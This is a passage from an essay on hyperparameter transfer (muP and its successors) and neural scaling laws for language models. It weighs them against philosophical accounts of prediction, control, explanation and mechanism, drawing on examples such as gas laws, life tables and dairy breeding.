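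The rule determines how settings should change with width, but the developer has to find the values themselves, such as the 0.001, by trial on the small model. The derivation also provides a quick test of the code, which Yang and colleagues call coordinate checking. The developer trains the network for a few steps at several widths and records the typical size of the numbers inside it. If any of these sizes grow or shrink steadily with width, the code contains a mistake.

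Other rules also keep the output from exploding, but Yang and colleagues argue that muP is the only one of its kind that lets settings transfer, because it changes every layer as much as possible without causing an explosion. Under the other rules, some or all of the layers stop learning anything new as the width goes to infinity. Such a layer's learning rate makes no difference in an infinitely wide network but still matters in a finite one, so the best settings at one width are a poor guide to the best settings at another.

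### From 40 million parameters to 6.7 billion

*Tensor Programs V* first tests the method on German-to-English translation. The target model had 40 million parameters, and the small model, a quarter as wide, had 4 million. With the same amount of compute, the team could try 5 combinations of settings on the target or 64 on the small model. Over 25 repeats of the whole search, the median translation score was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with transfer. The 25th-percentile scores were 33.62 and 35.27, respectively. The software's default settings, which had presumably been tuned a lot, scored 35.40. When the team copied the small model's settings without muP, training diverged, meaning the loss blew up.

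The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The small model had 40 million parameters and a width of 256. The team trained the small model 467 times, drawing random values from wide ranges for six settings, including the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights. Of these runs, 350 used 4 billion tokens and 117 used 16 billion. About a fifth of the runs diverged. Learning rate and initial scale mattered most, and the team left all but one of the other settings at their defaults.

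The small runs consisted of 350 runs on 4 billion tokens each and 117 runs on 16 billion each, or about 3.3 trillion tokens in total. Each token took 1/168 as much compute as in the target model, so the search used as much compute as training the target on about 20 billion tokens. The target trained on 300 billion tokens, so tuning took around 7 percent as much compute as pretraining.

With the transferred settings, the large model reached a loss of 1.98 nats, against 2.03 when the team retrained it with GPT-3's original settings. On many test tasks it did about as well as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. However, the retrained model mistakenly used an older way of encoding the positions of tokens. The transferred settings also made training diverge repeatedly until the team switched from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, and it lacked the resources to repeat the comparison run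 at that precision. It is therefore unclear how much of the 0.05-nat gain came from better settings. The result does show that a model of this size can be trained with settings that nobody had tuned on it, although the team had to change the number format to do so.

The team did not try other learning rates on the 6.7-billion-parameter model, so the experiment could not show that the transferred rate was the best one. Lingle tested several rates at a similar scale, using muP to train 12-layer models with about 2 million to 10 billion parameters, each at three base learning rates. The base rate is the rate for the narrowest model, and muP converts it for the others.

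| Parameters | Loss at base rate 0.004 | Loss at base rate 0.016 | Loss at base rate 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 3.791 | **3.766** | 3.814 |
| 40 million | 3.016 | **2.983** | 3.004 |
| 600 million | 2.513 | **2.459** | 2.466 |
| 10 billion | 2.238 | **2.167** | 2.169 |

The best of the three rates is the same at every size, so a model with 2 million parameters correctly identified the best of them for one with 10 billion. The exact optimum still seems to rise slowly with size, because the penalty for the highest rate shrinks from 0.048 nats in the smallest model to 0.002 in the largest, while the penalty for the lowest rate grows. Lingle tested a finer set of rates and confirmed a slight drift. Judging by the table, a developer who relied on the small model would lose very little.

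Researchers can also transfer settings from a large model to a small one. In a separate project, a language model with 6 billion parameters kept diverging during training. Yang and colleagues converted its settings to a model with 100 million parameters, which also became unstable, and retuning the small model solved the problem. In another case, a model of width 8,192 diverged. They transferred its settings to a model of width 256 and traced the failure there to attention scores that grew without limit.

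### Depth, batch size and training length

Developers also enlarge models by adding layers. In a transformer, the architecture of today's large language models, each layer adds its result to a running total and passes the total on. More layers can make the total larger, so developers have to scale down each layer's contribution. If the contributions of m layers pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would grow as √m, and dividing each by √m would keep it the same size. If they all pointed the same way, developers would have to divide each by m.

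In a later paper of the Tensor Programs series, Yang and other co-authors had favoured dividing by √m and doubted that any choice gave true transfer across depth. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, trained models with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate and initial scale stayed the same across depths, but only when they divided by m. They combined this choice with matching adjustments to other settings and named the rule CompleteP. To reach the same loss, models with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the input and output layers, needed 11.8 percent less compute under CompleteP than under muP when each rule used its best shape, and 34.4 percent less with 179 layers. The smaller figure matters more to most developers, who can avoid very deep models. They also found that the exact learning rate mattered less when they trained each model on 20 tokens per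 parameter, close to the compute-optimal recipe, than in shorter runs.

The work uncovered another fault in the 2020 experiments. Kaplan's team had found that the best models were about 100 times as wide as they were deep, and many developers adopted that ratio. But the team used the standard setup, under which the settings fit deep models badly, so the result was partly due to poor tuning of the deep models. With CompleteP, models only about 10 times as wide as they are deep came close to the best loss.

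*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2025) disputes that dividing by m is the only choice that works. In its experiments, settings also transferred across depth when dividing by √m, which gave a slightly lower loss in the largest model. It reports that the CompleteP paper contained an error in the scaling of a small constant in Adam, and that the published code did not follow the CompleteP paper's recommendation for that constant. Dey's team has since corrected both. The disagreement over depth may therefore come from programming details as much as from theory.

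The Apple team also worked out rules for batch size and training length. The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate, and making the batch four times as large halves the noise. Training on the same amount of text then takes a quarter as many steps. As long as noise dominates each gradient, doubling the learning rate keeps both the total progress and the total accumulated noise the same. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, has to double as well. In the team's tests, learning rates and weight decay transferred across batch sizes under this rule but not without it.

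Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that when training runs longer at the same batch size, the best learning rate falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps halves the rate. A square root corresponds to an exponent of 0.5, and other researchers had fitted values between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on model size. The rule for batch size comes from a mathematical model of noisy training, but the rule for length rests on experiments and on a hypothesis suggested by that model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues caution that the length rule may hold only for their learning-rate schedule, in which the rate falls along a cosine curve during training.

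They also tested how much it helps to tune each type of component separately instead of using one setting for the whole model. They searched at 50 million parameters and 1.6 billion tokens, where a model with the best single settings had to train 2.3 times as long to match one with separate settings. They then transferred both sets to 1.3 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens, about 420 times the compute. There, the model with separate settings reached the same loss roughly 1.3 times as fast. Since both models used transferred settings, that gain measures the value of finer tuning, not of transfer. The team does not know whether the gain shrank with scale because the transfer was imperfect or because the advantage would vanish in very large models anyway.

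### Where transfer fails or helps little

Most of the changes Lingle tested did not disrupt the transfer. Lingle changed one detail at a time and compared widths of 128, 512 and 2,048. The best learning rate carried over with a different schedule, with batches four times larger or smaller, and with several kinds of non-linear step. It did not reliably carry over when the normalization layers, which keep the model's internal numbers to a standard size, had scale factors learned during training. Lingle suggests leaving those factors out, because they also made the largest models worse.

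The usual weight decay also stopped the best learning rate from transferring out of the smallest model, although it did not change the best rate for the two larger ones. Dividing attention scores by √d instead of d stopped the transfer too. This failure is harder to explain with the theory, because Lingle kept d the same at every width, so the two choices differ only by a constant that should not matter. It disappeared when Lingle used 32-bit numbers and averaged over three random starts. It seems that rounding errors and chance can shift the best learning rate of a very narrow model.

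The most serious challenge comes from *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* by Zhou, Xing and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), which compares transfer with fitting a formula directly. They trained mixture-of-experts models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, at various learning rates, and fitted the best rate as a power law in model size and data. In their formula, the best rate is proportional to model size to the power −0.22 and the number of tokens to the power −0.35. Four times the data would lower it by about 38 percent, compared with 50 percent under the square-root rule. For the transfer method, they tuned a model with 2 billion parameters and converted its settings.

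They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each, using both methods. The models with the fitted learning rate did clearly better on English and Chinese exam questions throughout training. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the results cast doubt on transfer at large scale. But their transfer method combined rules for width, depth, weight decay and training length, and the comparison does not show which of them failed. The rule for length came from the Apple experiments with a cosine schedule, whereas Zhou's team kept the learning rate constant after warmup. The experiment shows that the combined rules did worse than a formula fitted on the same architecture and data mixture, at sizes not far below the targets.

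Zhou and colleagues also gave the input layer, the output layer, the hidden layers and the router (the part that picks the experts for each token) separate learning rates, and gained almost nothing. In models with the standard setup, Adam already updated all layers by similar amounts. This contradicts the Apple result, where separate learning rates for different components brought most of the gain. The two teams used different architectures, search methods and numbers of components, and neither tested the other's setup.

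### How much of the rule is derived

The 1/n in the rule for hidden layers can be derived before any training by counting how many weights feed into a unit at once, whereas the 0.076 exponent in Kaplan's scaling law came from fitting a line to measured losses. Whether or not such a derivation counts as understanding, it allows a check that a fitted curve does not. If a network's activations grow with width, either the code or the theory is wrong.

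The derivation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it assumes that the width is much larger than the number of training steps. Real runs are far from meeting that assumption. Lingle's largest model had a width of 8,192 and trained for 90,000 steps, and the small drift in its best learning rate may be one result. Yang and colleagues recommend a width of at least about 256 for the small model, a threshold they found by experiment.

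The small model must be wide enough for its best hyperparameters to match those of a very wide network, but its loss must still be far from that network's, or there would be no reason to train the large model. Both conditions hold at a width of 256, so the best hyperparameters settle much sooner than the loss does as width grows. Yang and colleagues call this a theoretical puzzle and leave it open. The theory gives the right rescaling in the infinite-width limit, but the method's practical success depends on a fact about finite networks that nobody has derived.

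The rescaling rules hardly depend on the content of the training data. In the two-layer example, the input and the target enter only through the number s, and the rule is the same for any value of s. The rule for Adam uses the number of inputs to a unit, their typical size, and the alignment of the updates with them. Yang and colleagues applied the same table of rules to small colour photographs, German sentences with English translations, and the general text used to train GPT-3.

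Only the rescaling is independent of the data. The tuned values may not carry over to other data or tasks, as Yang and colleagues note, and settings meant to prevent memorising, such as weight decay, depend on how much data there is. A developer who replaced a training mixture of recipes and court judgments with one of insults would still divide the hidden-layer learning rate by 16 when going from width 256 to 4,096, but might have to tune the small model's rate again first.

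## Prediction, control, explanation and mechanism as kinds of understanding

A developer who divides a learning rate by 16 and gets a healthy run has made a correct prediction and used it to control training. Whether that counts as understanding depends on which of at least four things the word means. It can mean predicting what a system will do, or controlling it, which requires knowing how its behaviour would change if something else were changed. It can also mean explaining why the system behaves as it does, or knowing its mechanism, which consists of its parts and how they produce the behaviour. Having one of these kinds of understanding does not prove that someone has the rest. A watchmaker has all four for a watch, but in older sciences people have often had some without the others.

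### Predicting without explaining

Philosophers of science once treated prediction and explanation as the same reasoning, done before or after the event. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, described an explanation as a deduction from general laws and particular conditions. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, in which the mercury first drops and then rises. The conditions are that a glass tube is partly filled with mercury and sits in hot water. The laws are that glass conducts heat slowly and that mercury expands more than glass. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury drops. Then the mercury warms and rises. Anyone who knew these laws and conditions beforehand could have predicted the drop, and Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served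 as a prediction.

They applied the standard strictly, treating "The car overturned because a tyre burst" as incomplete because nobody could have forecast the accident from the burst alone. By the same standard, the developer who worked out afterwards why a model ended up writing nothing but "yes" had a full explanation only if the same facts, gathered in time, would have allowed a forecast.

The converse is harder to defend, because many sound predictions explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the standard counterexamples. If a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, its shadow is 10/tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres long. Someone who measures the shadow can reverse the calculation to get the pole's height. Both deductions are valid and use the same law, but only the first explains anything, because the pole's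 height causes the shadow's length and not the other way round. In another example, no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so one can correctly deduce that a particular man taking them will not, but the pills are not the reason.

Barometers raise the same problem. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but as Siegel and Craver (2023) point out in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, the storm would come even if someone destroyed every barometer. A change in air pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm. All these predictions use reliable regularities but don't identify the cause of what they predict.

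### Controlling, and a forecast that offers no control

The philosopher of science James Woodward connects causation with control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), he holds that C causes E if some intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. The intervention must affect E only through C, so moving a barometer's needle just as a storm happens to arrive would not show that the needle causes storms. On this view, explaining an event means being able to say how it would have turned out if its causes had been different.

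Woodward adds that causal laws hold over a limited range of interventions. A spring's force grows in proportion to how far it stretches, but only up to a point, after which the spring deforms or breaks. Within that range, the law is a good guide to what a pull will do.

Life tables, which list the chance of dying at each age, predict deaths well but give almost no control over them. If a table gives 50-year-olds a 0.004 chance of dying within the year, an insurer with 100,000 customers of that age should expect 400 deaths. If the deaths are independent of each other, the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.004 × 0.996), or about 20, so the total will fall between 360 and 440 in about nineteen years out of twenty. The insurer can set a premium from this without any knowledge of medicine. But nobody can lower the number of deaths by changing a customer's age, and it would be a mistake to treat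 other columns in such tables as causes. For example, annuity buyers live longer on average than other people, mainly because healthy people are more likely to buy annuities, so selling one to a sick person will not lengthen their life.

The table also doesn't predict who will die. Each customer has a 0.4 percent chance of dying, and the total is predictable because individual luck largely cancels out across 100,000 people. The Stanford entry on scientific explanation describes the same gap in medicine. Most patients with a streptococcus infection who take penicillin recover, so we can conclude only that John Jones, who had the infection and took the drug, will probably recover. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed sorting patients into finer classes. If Jones has a strain that resists penicillin, the drug makes no difference to his chances. This gives a better forecast for Jones, but it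 requires knowing his strain, which nobody could learn from the overall recovery rate, however precisely measured.

### Gases before and after molecules

Boyle's law passes the test of control. In 1662 Robert Boyle published measurements showing that compressing a trapped gas at constant temperature leaves its pressure times its volume unchanged. Squeezing a litre of air at one atmosphere into half a litre raises its pressure to two atmospheres. People used the law for almost two centuries without an accepted account of what a gas consists of.

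Siegel and Craver discuss its later extension, the ideal gas law, which adds temperature and the amount of gas. If Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops, the law explains why, because it gives the effect of heating on the volume and implies that less heat would have caused less expansion. It does not explain why gases obey the law, because then the law itself is what needs explaining.

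The answer comes from molecules. Daniel Bernoulli gave a version of it in 1738, though most physicists accepted the idea only in the nineteenth century. Take one molecule of mass m that flies back and forth at speed v between two opposite walls of a cubic box with sides of length L. It travels 2L between hits on the same wall, so it hits that wall v/2L times a second. Each hit reverses its motion and gives the wall a push of 2mv, which makes an average force of mv²/L. With N molecules flying in all directions, a third of the motion lies along each axis, so the force on the wall is Nmv²/3L, where v² now stands for the average over the molecules. Dividing by the area of the wall, L², gives the pressure, and since L³ is the volume V,

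pV = Nmv²/3

The right side depends only on the number of molecules, their mass and their speed, and the speed depends on the temperature. So pV is constant at a constant temperature, which is Boyle's law.

The derivation also shows where the law should fail, because it treats molecules as points that exert no force on each other. Real molecules take up room and attract one another, so the law should be inaccurate for a cold or very dense gas, and it is. Carbon dioxide at 20 °C begins to turn liquid at a little under 60 atmospheres, and for a while further squeezing hardly raises the pressure. Someone with only Boyle's measurements on air would have had no reason to expect this.

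The main practical argument for wanting mechanisms is that a model of the mechanism shows why a system's relations hold, and therefore when they might change or break down. Craver makes this argument in *When mechanistic models explain*, where he notes that a model that merely summarises a system's behaviour can still predict it accurately. He cites the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, who gave chimpanzees a clear tube with a peanut inside, a stick to push it out, and a trap in the floor of the tube. Only three of the seven learned to avoid the trap, apparently by following the rule of inserting the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept following the rule. They seemed to have no idea why it had worked, so they could not tell that it no longer mattered.

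### Selecting cows for milk

Scaling laws have a closer parallel in animal breeding, where people forecast the result of a process that builds something without knowing how its insides work. The breeder's equation is

R = h²S

The selection differential S is the trait's average among the animals chosen as parents minus its average in the whole herd. The heritability h² is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences that parents pass on additively. The response R is the offspring's average minus the herd's.

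If a herd averages 9,000 kg of milk per cow per year and the parents chosen for breeding average 10,000 kg, S is the difference, 1,000 kg. Bulls give no milk, so breeders estimate their value from their daughters' yields. With a heritability of 0.3, the response is 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 kg, and the offspring should average 9,300 kg if the herd's feed and care stay the same. If the breeder selected only the cows and mated them with average bulls, S would be 500 kg and the response 150 kg.

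A breeder can use this equation without identifying a single gene. The breeder can estimate heritability by plotting offspring against the average of their two parents and taking the slope of the fitted line, just as a scaling exponent is the slope of a line through small training runs. The equation predicts the result of selection, and it gives control because the breeder decides how strictly to select. It also explains why the daughters of good cows give more milk than the rest of the herd, but by a smaller margin than their mothers did. It does not describe what the genes do in the cow's body.

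Other traits can change at the same time. In the United States, milk per cow roughly tripled between 1950 and the late 1990s, through better feeding and management as well as selection. Over the same period, the share of dairy cows that conceived at their first insemination fell from around two thirds to around 40 percent. Larger herds and changes in management explain part of the decline, but geneticists also found that genes associated with high yield tended to go with poorer fertility.

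The breeder's equation for milk has no term for this. To forecast it, one needs a second formula, in which the change in the other trait is

R₂ = r × (σ₂/σ₁) × R

Here r is the genetic correlation between the two traits, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the genetic standard deviations of milk yield and of the other trait. If σ₁ is 800 kg, σ₂ is 10 days for the interval between calvings, and r is 0.4, then a response of 300 kg of milk lengthens the interval by 0.4 × (10/800) × 300 = 1.5 days per generation. That is easy to miss in one generation but adds up to 15 days over ten.

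Breeders could control fertility without knowing the genetic mechanism, once someone had measured the right trait. Nordic programmes had included fertility in their selection from the 1970s. American evaluators began to rate bulls on their daughters' pregnancy rates in 2003, after which the genetic decline in fertility there levelled off and later reversed. But nobody could have learned from a forecast of milk yield, however accurate, that fertility was the trait to measure.

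### Seeing what follows without calculating

The philosopher Henk de Regt ties understanding to a skill. Beisbart reports in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that, for de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that agrees with observation, is free of contradictions, and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists who can see in broad terms what follows from it without exact calculation. For example, someone who grasps the molecular picture of a gas can see that heating a sealed can must raise the pressure, because the molecules strike the walls harder and more often. This ability depends on skill and training, so a theory may be intelligible to one group of scientists and not to another.

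De Regt and Dennis Dieks contrast such a theory with an oracle that makes perfect predictions but gives no grasp of where they come from. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) cites the passage in discussing neural networks that predict the activity of brain cells. Weather forecasting now has something close to an oracle. Beisbart describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers trained 32 neural networks to forecast quantities such as temperature for the whole globe, using almost no scientific knowledge about weather. The forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, and later networks have done better than conventional models. A meteorologist who reads a network's forecast of a thunderstorm does not learn from it why the storm will come. Beisbart argues that the meteorologist could learn this only if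 the network contained an explanation, and scientists typically do not know whether it does.

De Regt's test also counts against the idea that enough detail about the parts always amounts to understanding. Chirimuuta cites a 2015 paper by the neuroscientists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli, who note that researchers know every connection in an artificial network, its training rule and all its training data, yet still lack a meaningful understanding of how it works. Gao and Ganguli would likewise be reluctant to say that anyone understood how the brain produces a behaviour if the only way to predict that behaviour were to simulate a detailed circuit.

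The cases differ on this test. A breeder can see without arithmetic that selection will change a trait slowly if its heritability is low. Anyone can see that a life insurer with older customers will pay more death claims, but the life table does not show why death rates rise with age.

### Where loss laws and muP belong

Loss laws and muP satisfy more of these senses than critics sometimes allow, but almost always of the training process.

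| Sense | Loss laws | muP |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The average loss of a healthy run with the same recipe | Roughly the best learning rate and initial scale at a larger width |
| Control | Choose model size, data and compute to reach a lower loss | Set each layer's learning rate so that all layers learn and none explodes |
| Explanation | Why a run with more compute ends with a lower loss, but not why the law holds | Why copied settings make a wider model's training explode |
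| Mechanism | None | A sketch of the training step, exact only at infinite width |
| Seeing without calculating | Returns diminish, and a model too large for its text wastes compute | Twice the width needs half the learning rate in hidden layers |

The loss laws pass Woodward's test because researchers choose the size of each model and the amount of text it trains on, then measure the loss, rather than only observing a correlation like the one between buying an annuity and living long. Woodward also requires that an intervention affect the outcome only through the factor under study. Kaplan's 2020 experiments did not meet this requirement, because the small models were badly tuned as well as small.

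Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the regularities deep learning can predict, including the tendency of more compute to improve performance, typically hold only in closely related settings. A loss law needs refitting when a developer changes the architecture or the mixture of text, whereas the same law of gravity describes both falling objects on Earth and the Moon's orbit. Nguyen is right about this difference, but a law with a narrow range can still provide understanding. An engineer who knows how a particular spring responds to a load, and how far it can safely stretch, knows something real about springs. Nobody has a good theory of where a loss law stops working, however, so developers can find its limits only through new runs.

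The loss laws clearly do not explain the mechanism. Siegel and Craver quote a definition on which a model is merely phenomenal if it describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs, and whatever modifies its behaviour, without describing its relevant internal causal structure. A formula that predicts loss from model size and data fits this definition. Researchers have proposed several competing theories, but whether a deeper theory can supply the missing structure is still an open question. Craver warns that terms like "encode" and "represent" are harmless as placeholders for such gaps, but give an illusion of understanding if people forget that nobody has filled them in. "The larger model has a lower loss because it learned more patterns" has the same problem, unless the speaker can say which patterns and how the model uses them.

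muP is different because its derivation names parts, the weights that feed into a unit, and adds up what their updates do to it. With that picture a developer can answer questions that no one has tested, which is one of the abilities that Alison Hills, a philosopher whose account Beisbart summarises, requires for understanding why something is so. What if the optimizer were plain gradient descent instead of Adam? The size of each push would then depend on the slope, and the developer could work out a different rule for each layer. The account has gaps, including the unexplained fact that the best settings settle at a much smaller width than the loss does. Craver's term for an account with some of the parts and some gaps is a mechanism sketch, and muP is a good one.

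But it sketches how training changes a network, regardless of what the network learns. At most, it describes the typical size of the numbers inside the trained model, and we can't infer from that what any of them represent.

The loss is a property of the trained model, so a loss law predicts something about the model as well as about its training. It predicts an average over a large amount of text. Loss laws therefore let us predict and control one number for the trained model, but neither they nor muP explain anything the model writes or identify the mechanism that produces it.

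### Why knowledge of one level need not carry over

Yudkowsky and Soares object that developers' knowledge is at the wrong level. The best-known account of such levels is in *Vision* (1982) by David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. He thought one can ask three questions about any device that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. A cash register, for example, adds prices. It may add digits from right to left and carry, using either toothed wheels or transistors. Someone can know that it adds without knowing which parts it uses, or the reverse.

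The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a related distinction between three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance predicts its behavior from its material and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that it works as designed, and so can expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without opening it. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as having beliefs and aims, and expects it to do what would serve them. A person playing against a chess computer usually takes the intentional stance and expects it to recapture, if it can, after losing its queen. An engineer with the full circuit diagram could arrive at the same move by working through every switch, which would amount to running the machine by hand.

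Developers know exactly what arithmetic a language model performs and what objective it was trained on. But they can't infer from these alone what intermediate procedure the trained network uses to, say, add two numbers or decide whether to refuse a request. Whether the intentional stance is useful for such a model is part of the debate about what models want.

Knowledge can fail to pass from a higher level to a lower one because many different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level value. A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 has the same average loss as one that gives them 0.1 and 0.5, though the two models disagree about both tokens. We can easily calculate the loss from the probabilities, but we can't recover the probabilities from the loss. With billions of parameters and an average over a million tokens, far more information is lost.

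An explanation that leaves out microscopic detail can still be a good one, as the gas laws show. A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a physicist who tracked each one would learn nothing useful about the pressure that a gauge does not show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal explanation describes two views that generalize this point. Michael Strevens holds that a good explanation keeps only what makes a difference, so an explanation of why a window broke should leave out the exact path of every shard. Robert Batterman and others point to magnets and fluids, which behave alike near certain critical temperatures although their microscopic parts have little in common. The mathematics explains this similarity by showing that most of the microscopic detail is irrelevant.

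There has long been a dispute on this point in neuroscience. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations, based on the squid's giant nerve fibre, for the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve. The equations predict many electrical features of many kinds of nerve cell. Craver thinks they fall short of an explanation because they leave out the molecular machinery that lets charged particles through the cell's membrane, and he argues that Hodgkin and Huxley thought so too. *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* defends the opposite view, that the molecules were left out on purpose and the model explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many small events.

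Someone could defend the loss laws in the same way. Loss is to a language model as pressure is to a gas, and asking what each parameter means is like asking where each molecule is. This seems right for questions about loss. A researcher who knew the function of every parameter in a small model might forecast the loss of a large one no better than a line fitted to a few dozen runs would.

The comparison with a gas breaks down because people care about a model's individual answers, while nobody who uses a gas cares what one molecule does. One answer barely changes a model's average loss, just as one molecule barely changes a gas's pressure. Suppose two models assign the same probability to every token of a million-token test except one, to which the first gives a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.00001. Their losses on that token differ by 10.8 nats, but their average losses differ by only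 about 0.00001 nats. A one percent error in a forecast of Chinchilla's loss would be nearly two thousand times as large as that difference in average loss.

A life table is a better comparison than a gas. An insurer can use it to predict total deaths, but a patient can't use it to predict their own, though both needs are reasonable. Rare answers may follow their own laws, which developers could fit, just as fertility in dairy cows turned out to have its own heritability and correlation with milk yield. But someone would have to choose which rare answers to measure, and they could not use the loss curve to decide.

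## Theories that try to explain why the scaling laws hold

Physicists explained the gas laws in terms of molecules. Researchers have proposed several comparable explanations for the scaling laws for loss, but they have not agreed on one. Most of these theories can produce a power law, so observing one is little help in deciding which theory is right. Predicting the exponent is a harder test. If the exponent in a theory depends on a specific quantity, researchers can measure that quantity separately, calculate the exponent from it, and compare the result with training runs.

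Comparing a theory's exponent with a measured one requires knowing whether the fit included a floor, the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.4 nats, of which 1.8 is the floor, and the other 0.6 shrinks as one over the cube root of model size. Doubling the model cuts the 0.6 to 0.476 and the total to 2.276. Someone who fitted a power law to the total, without a floor, would read that 5 percent drop as an exponent of about 0.076. Kaplan's team published that exponent for model size in 2020, while Hoffmann's team, whose formula has a floor, found 0.34, so a theory that explains one of these exponents does not automatically explain the other.

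### The dimension of the data

One of the older theories treats training as curve fitting. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, credit it to Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, who relate the exponent to the dimension of the data manifold, the surface on which the data lie. For example, photographs of one face that turns left and right and nods up and down may have a million pixels each, but the two angles are enough to tell them apart, so the photographs form a two-dimensional surface in a million-dimensional space.

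When a smooth curve is approximated with N straight pieces, each piece has a width of 1/N. The gap between the curve and a piece shrinks with the square of the width, so the squared error shrinks with the fourth power, and ten times as many pieces make it 10,000 times smaller. Over a two-dimensional surface, ten times as many pieces make each one only about three times narrower, so the squared error falls by a factor of 100. In d dimensions, the squared error falls as 1/N^(4/d). An exponent of 1/3 would then correspond to 12 dimensions, and 0.076 to about 53. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues extended the theory to the amount of data.

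Sharma and Kaplan tested this idea on small networks trained to imitate randomly generated ones, which let them choose the dimension of the data. Text is harder to test because it consists of separate tokens and has no obvious dimension to measure. Michaud and colleagues point out that if a function combines many inputs in small groups, the size of the largest group may matter rather than the dimension of the data. For example, a network that adds 100 numbers two at a time only has to learn a function of two inputs.

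### Many skills, learned in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues propose a theory called the quantization model, which makes three assumptions. First, what a language model must learn comes in separate chunks, such as a fact or a rule for adding numbers, and the model either has a chunk or lacks it. Second, models learn the most useful chunks first. Third, the frequencies with which the chunks are needed to predict text follow a power law.

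A toy version shows how these assumptions produce a scaling law. Let each token require exactly one skill, and let the skill ranked k in frequency account for a share 1/(k(k+1)) of all tokens. The commonest skill then covers half of them, the next a sixth, and the next a twelfth. The shares add up to 1. A model has a loss of 1 nat on a token if it has the right skill and 4 nats if it doesn't. Once it has learned the n commonest skills, the remaining ones cover a share 1/(n+1) of the tokens, so its average loss is

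L = 1 + 3/(n + 1)

If each skill takes up 1,000 parameters, models of increasing size look like this:

| Parameters | Skills learned | Average loss | Loss where skill 5 is needed | Loss where skill 20 is needed | Loss where skill 50 is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4 | 1.60 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9,000 | 9 | 1.30 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 19,000 | 19 | 1.15 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 49,000 | 49 | 1.06 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
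| 99,000 | 99 | 1.03 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average falls smoothly, and its excess over 1 nat is nearly proportional to one over the number of parameters. Each of the last three columns has a single abrupt step. When the model acquires skill 50, its loss on the tokens that need that skill drops by 3 nats, but the average drops by only 3/(50 × 51), or about 0.0012. A developer with the first four rows could forecast the average in the fifth row almost exactly without knowing which skills the larger model would gain.

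Someone who could count how often text requires a skill could better predict when models will gain it. Skill 50, for example, is needed for one token in 2,550. That frequency gives the skill's rank, and the rank gives the size of the smallest model that has it. Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers might forecast new capabilities this way. But a developer would need a name for the skill and a way to recognise the tokens that depend on it, and a loss curve provides neither.

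The theory also links the exponent for model size to the exponent for data. If a model needs 100 examples to learn a skill, it needs 255,000 tokens of text to learn skill 50 and 1,010,000 to learn skill 100. Twice the skills take about four times the text, so the exponent is 1 for parameters but 1/2 for data. In general, if the exponent for parameters is α, the one for data is α/(α + 1), which is always smaller. The published laws for language models do not clearly agree with this. Kaplan's exponents are 0.076 for size and 0.095 for data, but for that size exponent the theory predicts 0.071 for data. Hoffmann's original constants had the smaller exponent for data, but Epoch AI's corrected exponents are 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data. These exponents come from small runs and are too uncertain to refute the theory, but they don't support it.

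Michaud's team first tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies they set to follow a power law. In each subtask, a network received a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to report whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd. Across network widths from 10 to 500 units and training sets from 10,000 to 5 million examples, the average loss fell roughly as a power law, while the loss on any one subtask stayed high and then dropped suddenly. This shows that the mechanism can work if the data have the right structure, but the team had built that structure into the task.

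To study real language, the team used Pythia, a series of open models of increasing size that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text. On some tokens the loss fell abruptly at one size, as in the toy model, but on most it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most tokens depend on many skills, but a process without discrete pieces would produce the same pattern. The sudden drops could also be noise, since the team had only one training run at each size. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete pieces.

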